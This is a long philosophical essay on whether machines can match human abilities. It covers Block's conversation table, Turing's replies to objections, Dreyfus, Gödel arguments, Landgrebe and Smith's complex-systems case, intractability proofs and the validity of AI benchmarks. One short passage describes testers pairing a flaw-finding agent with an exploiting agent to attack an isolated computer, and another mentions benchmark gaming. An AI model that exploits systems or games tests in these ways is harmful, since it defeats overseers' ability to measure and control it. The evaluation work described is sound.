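### Goldbach's conjecture

The conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes grew out of a letter Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler in 1742. For example, 28 is 11 + 17. A person who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample can suppose that the conjecture is true, or that some enormous even number breaks the rule, without noticing a contradiction in either case.

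On the usual view, mathematical truths could not have been false. So either the truth or the falsity of a mathematical conjecture must be impossible, although both seem conceivable. Picturing a mathematician announcing a proof doesn't show that the conjecture could be true, because the mathematician might have made a mistake.

Both suppositions are conceivable only in the negative sense, which reflects the limits of what the person has worked out. When someone says that there is no contradiction in the idea of a machine with some ability, they usually mean that nobody has found one. How strongly this supports their claim depends on how hard people have looked and whether they would have recognised a contradiction.

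### Block's conversation machine

A machine can also be logically possible even when there is no realistic prospect of building it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

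Block imagines a machine that would respond sensibly to anything anyone said to it for an hour. He says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He uses the example to attack the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies.

The list would be far too long to store. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible 100-word exchanges. Most would be nonsense, but if only one in 10^100 made sense, 10^300 would remain. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could hold an entire sequence, a list of all the 20-word sequences would use up every atom. For an hour of conversation, Block estimates about 10^1500 strings.

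Block answers that his argument needs only logical possibility, because he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if it misclassifies any coherent case. Logical possibility is enough for that purpose, but it would not be enough for a company that promised to build the machine. According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing by arguing that he proposed his test for use in the actual world, where the table cannot exist, so the table is not a counterexample.

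McDermott questions whether the table would be unintelligent. He imagines that scientists have a program that fully models a human mind, and that another program automatically converts it into a table to make it run faster. No programmers would have thought up the replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with thoughts, we should credit the table with them too. This dispute is about intelligence and doesn't affect the claim about capability, because the table would reliably succeed at an hour of conversation whether or not it thinks.

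The calculation shows only that one method of machine conversation is infeasible. Language models converse without a table of this kind, computing each reply from parameters that fit easily in a data centre.

### When people cannot imagine how a machine could do something

People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that no machine can do something because they can't imagine how one could. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described this as "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity".

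By 1950, Turing had often heard people grant that machines could do certain things but insist that they would never do X. He called these claims "arguments from various disabilities". His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, so he tried to explain why they believed them.

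Turing thought that people who doubted what machines could do were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had one narrow purpose and varied little in what they did. They took these to be features of all machines. He thought many of the limitations came from lack of memory, since machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote. He compared the mistake to that of English children who meet many people, all from one small part of the world, and decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

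Turing answered some of the objections by describing a method. Critics said that a judge could always identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic, so he suggested programming it to make deliberate mistakes. They also said that a machine could not be the subject of its own thought, and he pointed out that a program could help write its own instructions or predict the effects of changes to its own structure. He noticed that such replies rarely impressed anyone, because once people knew the method, they thought it too mechanical to count.

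Ada Lovelace's objection was more specific. In notes published in 1843, she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that the machine could originate anything, but this lack of evidence did not show that it couldn't. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other machine of the same general type. If any such machine could originate something, then so could the Engine, given the right program. Turing's reply removes a reason to deny that machines can originate things, but it gives no reason to think that any of them can.

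He also considered a version of the objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. This reply is weaker, because his surprise may show only that his calculations were careless, which need not impress a critic who doubts that machines are original. But it does expose the hidden assumption that a person who knows a machine's instructions also knows everything that follows from them.

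### What became of Dreyfus's doubts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had better reasons for doubt than most of the people Turing answered. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he examined the programs of the time and argued that their early successes would not carry over to harder problems. He said people can tell what is relevant, tolerate ambiguity and recognise patterns without following explicit rules, and he thought researchers would fail in their attempts to write such rules down.

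Chess was the most public test. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He protested, reasonably, that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it did not need the human way of seeing a chessboard that Dreyfus had described.

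Dreyfus's doubts about language and pattern recognition were partly borne out. Hand-written rules worked poorly for interpreting ambiguous sentences or recognising faces, much as he had expected, but programs later learned to do both from large numbers of examples. He was therefore right about an approach that most researchers of his day favoured, but the title of his book, *What Computers Can't Do*, is wrong if taken literally.

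In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus accepted that learning programs avoided some of his earlier criticism, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. By training on text and on people's ratings of their answers, language models have since learned a great deal about what people find relevant, though they have no bodies. Their success with text is only weak evidence that a machine could learn the physical skills of a nurse or a carpenter in the same way.

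Dreyfus's arguments and the proof about Checker both concern things that computers supposedly cannot do. The proof is stronger because it covers every program, including those nobody has thought of, while Dreyfus's arguments covered only the methods he knew about. Showing that no machine can do something requires a reason that applies to all methods, and being unable to think of a method is not such a reason.

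### What conceivability is good for

Turing thought scientists could make conjectures as long as they made clear which statements were conjectures and which were proven facts. "Conjectures are of great importance since they suggest useful lines of research," he wrote. He conjectured that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would be able to imitate a person in typed conversation so well that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was the machine.

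Turing's prediction included figures, so people could later check it. No program had met his standard by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5, when instructed to adopt a persona, for the human 73% of the time. This far exceeded Turing's standard, but it came about 25 years later than he predicted and required much more than the 125 megabytes of storage he expected. In 2015 OpenAI's founders discussed an AI that works through a screen, keyboard and mouse, and researchers can now measure that ability with tests such as OSWorld.

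Imagined cases are also useful for exposing assumptions. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time and seems to be a genius. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are really playing each other and Jones needs no skill at chess. Even if no real Jones exists, the example shows that when we judge players by their moves, we assume they chose those moves themselves. Someone testing an AI system can check the corresponding assumption by finding out where its answers came from.

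Finally, people can imagine dangers to draw up a list of what to test for. This is a much more modest use than treating each danger as a forecast or as sufficient grounds for regulation. For example, once someone has imagined that an agent that finds flaws and an agent that exploits them might be dangerous together, testers can connect the two, have them attack an isolated computer, and count how often they get in.

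## The argument from the brain, and attempts to prove that machines cannot match it

Sutskever's remark that the brain is a biological computer, so that a digital computer should be able to do the same things, starts from something that exists. This makes it stronger than an argument from imagination, but it leaves out some steps. In full, the argument from the brain has four premises:

1. People have the abilities in question.
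2. They have them because of physical processes in their brains and bodies.
3. Some machine could achieve whatever those processes achieve.
4. People can find and build such a machine with feasible resources.

If all four premises are true, people can build a machine that does everything people do. Without the fourth, the argument shows only that such a machine is possible in principle. Several critics who say that machines will never match people are disputing the fourth premise, even when they say they are disputing the third.

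### What people can do, and how they do it

It is easy to overestimate human abilities. No one person can do everything that people can do collectively. A surgeon who replaces hips, for example, usually can't tune a piano. People also make mistakes, so a machine could match them without being infallible. They do most of their difficult work with tools, colleagues and written records.

Most of the evidence that these abilities depend on physical processes comes from the effects of disturbances to the brain. A stroke can take away speech, and alcohol slows a driver's reactions. Someone who believes in a non-physical mind can reply that the mind needs a working brain to act through. But the premise concerns only what people can do, so it leaves open whether physics can explain what it is like to be conscious. David Chalmers doubts that it can, but still argues that machines will match human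 abilities.

Some of the firmest critics of AGI accept that the mind is physical. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that mathematics makes AGI impossible. They still describe their position as a version of strict materialism.

Other critics say that general intelligence requires a body. A contributor to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the reply that this requirement reflects "an anthropocentric bias", but finds the reply poor. The contributor understands the critics to mean that an intelligent being has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that flesh is special. This is a reasonable condition, but machines can meet it to some extent. An agent that runs code and reads the error message gets feedback, although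 it is much narrower than the feedback a carpenter gets from a piece of wood.

### Could a computer simulate a brain?

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed the Church-Turing thesis. It holds that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by mechanically following rules, given unlimited paper and time. The thesis doesn't directly apply to brains, because much of what brains do may not consist of following rules.

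The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version of the Church-Turing thesis in 1985. As Landgrebe and Smith describe it, a universal computing machine using finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system that can exist with finite resources. Deutsch showed that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. If his version of the thesis is true and the brain is a finite physical system, some computer could simulate a brain.

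An ordinary computer can approximate quantum systems too, but the computation needed rises very quickly with the number of particles. A complete description of n two-state particles generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10^26, so a particle-by-particle simulation on an ordinary computer is infeasible.

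The argument from the brain doesn't require a full simulation of the brain. A pocket calculator gets the same sums right as an abacus without simulating any beads, and a machine could likewise match a person while leaving out every detail of the brain that makes no difference to what the person can do.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI. He allowed that a disaster or a decision not to proceed could prevent this. An emulation copies the brain's internal workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour approximately. Its builders would not need to understand intelligence, because they could copy the brain's parts and their connections.

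How hard it is to emulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. If behaviour depends only on when nerve cells fire and how strongly they are connected, an emulation would have to cover about 86 billion cells and their connections. If the chemistry inside each cell also matters, it would have to include far more detail. In either case, someone has to measure these details in a real brain. Chalmers's claim that people will be able to emulate a brain is therefore a claim about feasibility, and the existence of brains gives it little support.

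### What the universal approximation theorem leaves open

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that one layer of such units between input and output is enough to approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. For every such function f and every margin of error ε, however small, there is a network g for which

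|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The theorem is fairly easy to understand for a network with a single input. If the fixed curve is S-shaped, each unit produces a smooth step. A step up followed by a step down makes a bump, and many narrow bumps of different heights can approximate any continuous curve, much as the bars of a bar chart do. This crude method becomes impractical with more inputs. If each input needs ten bumps, 100 inputs need 10^100 of them, which makes the network about as impractical as Block's table of conversations. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small enough to build.

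If a person's behaviour is a function from situations to responses, the theorem suggests that some network could represent it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem doesn't show that training on finite data would find the right settings. Their objection is correct and applies to existence theorems generally.

They also object that the theorem covers a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the world is open and changing, and people may not respond to it according to any stable function. These points are less damaging. The world may be open-ended, but a person perceives it through senses with a limited range, during a limited life. And although the same person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Friday, one can treat everything that happened to them in between as part of the input. The function then becomes stable, or at least its probabilities do, but the input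 becomes enormous, and the difficulty is again finding the network.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) finds the same pattern in many other objections to language models. He sorts them by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, computable but intractable, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what these networks can represent, or not a computational process at all. Surprisingly many are about learning, including some that sound much stronger. For example, Guerzhoy reads Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world as a claim that they can't learn one from text, since a large enough network could presumably represent one.

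### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer can match human mathematicians. They relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent system of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) sets out a version about statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every whole number passes some test a computer can carry out. Suppose a machine M proves exactly the statements of this type that a person can prove. Gödel's method produces another such statement, G, which M cannot prove if everything M proves is true. If the person knows that M proves only truths, they can work out that G is true and so prove something M can't. The same reasoning applies to any M, so no machine can prove exactly what the person can. The argument assumes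 that the person never accepts a false statement of this type, or can at least trust M not to prove one. The standard reply is that people make mistakes. It is also doubtful that anyone could inspect a program as complicated as a mathematician's brain and establish that it never errs.

Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out every kind of machine. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose thinks human thought may be a computation in some sense, though not one that a Turing machine can perform. If human thought depends on unusual physics in the brain, engineers might be able to build a device that uses the same physics.

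### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The most detailed recent case against AGI is Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Its first edition appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT (*In Our Own Image*, 2024). The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons.

They argue that computers can only run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce its behaviour. They think human intelligence is the product of such a system, a person living in a natural and social environment. In their terms, explicit equations can capture a "logic system" but not a "complex system". The parts of a complex system depend on one another, several forces act on it at once, it never settles into equilibrium, and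 the range of states it can be in keeps changing.

The mathematical centre of their case is the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time, along a single course of events, equals its average across all possible courses of events. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes with time t,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where E[X] is the average across all the possibilities. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Anyone who followed one molecule for long enough would find it in every part of the bottle equally often, which is also how all the molecules are spread out at any moment. Heating or shaking the bottle makes the motion non-ergodic.

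They take a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail goes from $100 to $150 to $90. Over many rounds, a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

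The gap grows quickly. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but someone who has tossed 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead at that point. A few very lucky players hold most of the money, so the group's average is a poor guide to what will happen to one person.

Machine learning also relies on averages. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples, and developers use the average error on other examples to estimate how the model will do later. This estimate is reliable if future situations come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside any distribution that developers have sampled, so a low error in testing does not guarantee good performance in the world.

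Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but this doesn't show that machines must fail. The coin game is non-ergodic, and a few lines of code can simulate it perfectly. They accept that the game can be modelled, but say the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack recurring patterns. Their conclusion then depends on the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish. Human life also contains many recurring patterns, such as grammar, seasons and the way people behave in queues.

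People's past experience doesn't guarantee that they will handle the next surprise either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Since they accept that the brain is a physical system, they need a reason why it can respond to new situations and no computer could, and the mathematics of averages doesn't provide one.

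Researchers can also test how much a machine can learn about a particular system. In 2026, Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko published a study of when learning a system's dynamics from data succeeds or fails. According to the University of Cambridge, their algorithm found hidden patterns in how ice is declining and outperformed leading AI models at a fraction of the cost. Landgrebe and Smith had named the global climate in 2019 as an example of a system that eludes mathematical modelling. A model of declining ice covers only part of the climate, but it is already useful.

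### Their objections to the physics argument

Landgrebe and Smith object to the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is physical. They point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature. Both points are fair, but showing that no computer could match the brain requires evidence that brains do something uncomputable, and Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that brains do.

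Landgrebe and Smith next object that the principle helps only someone who already knows the equations that govern the brain and its exact initial state. The simulation would require specifying the state of some 10^26 particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements. But Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once they are known. Their objection therefore does not refute the third premise, but concerns whether people can find the machine.

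They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment. This is true, but a person isn't such a model either. An exact simulation of an experienced nurse, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would handle an unexpected emergency as well as the nurse would, which is all the argument from the brain requires.

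### Does a machine need a perfect model?

Landgrebe and Smith assume that a machine would need an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence, or of the world it acts in. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, thinks this is their main mistake (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, 2024). He says one system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. AGI needs at most a simulation, and it doesn't have to simulate a particular person, because human abilities cover a range and a machine only has to fall within it.

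Landgrebe and Smith write that a self-driving car needs the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide, and that no one can achieve this where complex systems are involved. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not perfect either, and that self-driving cars would be an improvement if they reduced the total number of serious accidents, even if they caused new kinds of accidents.

He also argues that leaving things out makes a model useful. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know about temperature and lift, and knowing the position of every gas atom would only distract the pilot. People likewise get by with very incomplete ideas of the world.

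Landgrebe and Smith reply in their book that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. This growth is a serious problem for a forecast that runs for weeks without new information. It matters much less to a driver, or to a machine with sensors, because either can check the road again a moment later and correct the steering.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs part of their case as the "Coping Argument". Computers cannot adequately model some complex systems, yet people cope. If people's brains were computers, they could cope only by adequately modelling some of these systems. Therefore, their brains are not computers.

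The argument depends largely on what "adequately" means. Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith use "adequate" to mean perfect. If so, people manage without adequate models, and a computer might too. In Simon's reconstruction, a model is adequate if its predictions are reliable enough for its purpose. But then it is hard to see how anyone could know that no computer model of these systems will ever be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people cope by some means other than modelling, but they would have to show that no computer could use those means, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

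Rapaport's other main criticism is about the word "cannot". The claim that mathematicians know of no way to model complex systems is much weaker than the claim that there is no way. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger claim, and compare it to the proof that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Rapaport points out that they offer no such proof; they show at most that current methods fail.

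Smith's description of the obstacle supports this reading. When the book appeared, he said that overcoming it would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath" (University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule* (2022)). The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the view that no such revolution will come. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either.

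Rapaport compares the impossibility argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. The comparison shows that the argument considers only one method, but it doesn't show that anyone has found another that works. Rapaport acknowledges that a machine's model of the world may have to be close to complete, and that we don't know how close.

### Would the argument rule out what machines already do?

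If an argument concludes that machines cannot do something, and they then do it, at least one step in the argument is wrong. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that machine learning could not be extended to cope with human dialogue, except in very restricted settings. They gave three reasons: no known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue, dialogue varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough training data, and the words alone don't contain everything needed to interpret them.

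Language models now converse on an open-ended variety of subjects. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations, questioners usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. A five-minute chat doesn't test dialogue "in its full generality", which is what Landgrebe and Smith were writing about, but their three obstacles should also apply to ordinary conversation about anything a user brings up. Developers got that far by training neural networks on much more text, without needing a new kind of calculus.

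Landgrebe and Smith say in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, a later reply to critics, that language models don't understand their prompts or their own answers, "because they do not know anything", and merely compute the likeliest sequence of symbols. Even if this is true, it answers a different question from the one they posed in 2019, when they set aside whether machines could be conscious and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and take part in dialogue.

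By October 2026 they were describing language models as partial models of a complex system, and saying that the models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. This is more consistent with the evidence, but it makes their theory harder to test, because the theory now allows partial models without specifying how good they can get.

Landgrebe and Smith do make one prediction, that tests with constantly renewed material, kept out of training, will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since most long sentences that users type are new. If they mean unfamiliar kinds of situation, GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the prediction, although ordinary life is less orderly than a game. They also complain that developers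 have contaminated or gamed many benchmarks, but they accept that a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent.

Other philosophers have gone to the opposite extreme. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) introduces an article in which Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues from machine learning theory and linguistics say that LLMs already have human-level intelligence. One can reject that conclusion and still think the 2019 argument failed.

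### Does evolution show that people can find such a machine?

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it or aiming at it. Engineers can do both, so it seems they should be able to produce it too. Chalmers included an argument of this kind in his 2010 paper, alongside the one about emulation. If it works, it directly supports the premise that people can produce a machine that matches human intelligence.

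Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this reasoning in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) and identified a problem of observer selection. Whether intelligent life develops on one suitable planet in ten or only one in 10^20, anyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves will be living on a planet where it did. We would make the same observation in both cases, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may be very weak evidence that it evolves easily.

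How weak it is depends on a disputed question about probability. Some philosophers think that our existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers, so they favour the theory that intelligence evolves easily. Others think we should reason only from the fact that we are typical of whatever observers there are, and for them the problem remains.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider evidence that is less affected by observer selection. Octopuses and crows can solve fairly difficult problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Some forms of intelligence have therefore evolved more than once, and human observers would have existed even if octopuses had not become intelligent. This suggests that once animals have simple nervous systems, evolution can fairly often produce intelligence similar to an octopus's. But octopuses lack human abilities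 such as algebra, so the evidence doesn't cover the later steps that led to people.

Even if intelligence evolves easily, evolution took hundreds of millions of years and had a whole planet of animals to work with. Engineers have much less time, but they can plan ahead, borrow ideas from the brain and train machines on what people have already written. Nobody knows how to weigh these advantages and disadvantages precisely. Evolution shows that a physical search can find human intelligence, but it doesn't show how much time and resources engineers would need to do the same.

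### A theorem about learning to behave like people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so they grant that a suitable program exists. They deny that anyone can find it in a realistic amount of time, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

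They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. The data contain no errors and no bias. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and only the length of the finished program is limited. The standard she has to meet is also very low. With some reasonable probability, she must find a program A whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance:

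Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in s, and n is the length of the description that s needs. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them, a random guess is human-like 1% of the time. The program has to beat this rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

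A method is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n. With n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. The theorem is that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no tractable method can do what Dr Ingenia wants.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is intractable to tell which is true.

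Now suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. One could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new strings. If any program beats chance after enough repetitions, a perfect program exists; otherwise, there isn't one. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia has no such method.

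They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks. They also argue that dividing the work into separate abilities would not help, because engineers who could quickly learn and combine all the parts would have a fast way to learn the whole.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024; published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, 2026) finds the error in the step where the labelled strings stand in for human behaviour. Dr Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns that no person would ever produce. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer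 scientists have long known. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are hard to learn.

Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out too much. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

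Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules. A learning system can exploit structure if its design suits the material, as the design of the first networks to do well on ImageNet suited photographs. Children learn to talk within a few years, so a system that starts with the right structure can learn at least some kinds of human behaviour. This does not settle whether engineers can find a suitable starting structure for everything people do.

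Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so their behaviour includes patterns that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can do this in their heads. If they write down their intermediate steps and the data include them, learning may become much easier. If the data omit something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody could learn to predict the result, but this is hardly the ability we care about. He thinks a successful proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

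Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue, independently of their theorem, that anyone who says AGI is inevitable needs a method that is bound to find it in a realistic time, and that nobody has shown they have one.

Even a correct proof of intractability might matter less in practice than it seems to. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern criticises the argument that AI will stay weak because larger problems take far more computation to solve. Gwern points out that an AI could use more resources or more efficient methods, and that a small advantage in intelligence can have a large effect. People face intractable problems too. A delivery company can't always find the shortest route through 1,000 towns, so it uses a reasonably short one.

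In his 2026 paper on scepticism, Guerzhoy connects intractability with the origin of human intelligence. Most computer scientists believe, without proof, that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If this is true, and no physical process can tractably produce beings with human language, then our appearance was an exponentially unlikely event that we can observe only because we are its result. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than believe this. Nobody has proved that producing such beings is intractable, however, and someone who denies it can accept P ≠ NP without believing that our appearance was so unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom's point also makes the unlikely event somewhat less absurd, because it would happen somewhere in a large enough universe, and there would be people to discuss it only where it had happened.

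### How much of the argument survives

The premises that people have these abilities and that physical processes produce them are very well supported. The premise that some machine could achieve the same things is also well supported, though unproven. It would be false if the brain relied on a process that no machine could reproduce, but there is no good evidence of one. The argument from Gödel assumes that mathematicians are more reliable than they are. Landgrebe and Smith's better objections are about how hard it is to find the right model.

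The premise that people can find such a machine with feasible resources is much less certain. Neither Landgrebe and Smith nor van Rooij and colleagues have shown that it is false, but their failure to do so is not evidence that it is true. Evolution provides some support, though observer selection weakens it. The best support comes from machines that already do part of what people do, and it is strongest for abilities similar to those the machines have shown.

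The argument from the brain therefore doesn't show when a machine might match people. People had brains 50,000 years ago, so its first three premises were already true then, although nobody could have built even a simple calculator. It doesn't show what such a machine would cost either. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that human abilities need not take much power once the right device exists, but not how much it would cost to discover or build another. Nor does the argument show which method would work. It would be equally sound if the first machine to match people were a language model, an emulated brain or something nobody has thought of yet.

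## From test results to a claim of capability

When a system does well on a test, people usually want to draw a conclusion about what it can do outside the test. That conclusion assumes that the test requires the ability in question, that the system had not already seen the answers and that the scoring was right. It also assumes that the developers didn't publish only their best results. If the claim compares machines with people, the tests they took need to be comparable.

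Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as a central idea in the science of measurement that AI evaluators have largely neglected. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, think the trouble often starts because AI researchers tend to go straight from a vague concept to a test. Social scientists first define the concept explicitly, then design a test to fit the definition. Someone measuring "coding ability", for instance, might define it as fixing reported faults in an unfamiliar program without breaking anything else. The definition makes it easier to identify what the test has missed, because critics can object that the definition leaves out readable code or that the test doesn't fit the definition.

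### Three questions about a science test

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, tells policymakers to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a science test that developers often cite as evidence that their models can reason.

In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Other specialists in the field of each question got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Random guessing would give about 25%.

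Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of test questions, and its developer says that it has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities", a phrase Stanford HAI quotes from Anthropic. HAI distinguishes between a criterion, which testers can measure directly, and a construct, which they can only infer. The model's accuracy on the test is a criterion, while graduate-level reasoning is a construct.

The score strongly supports the claim that the model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind in these three sciences, provided the questions had not leaked. It supports the claim about reasoning much less, because the model may have recalled a similar problem or eliminated the unlikely options, and scientists rarely get four options to choose from in their work. Testers could get better evidence by removing the options, or by changing a quantity in each problem so that the right answer changes.

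The same result can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. It makes little sense to call a test valid without saying which claim it is supposed to support.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

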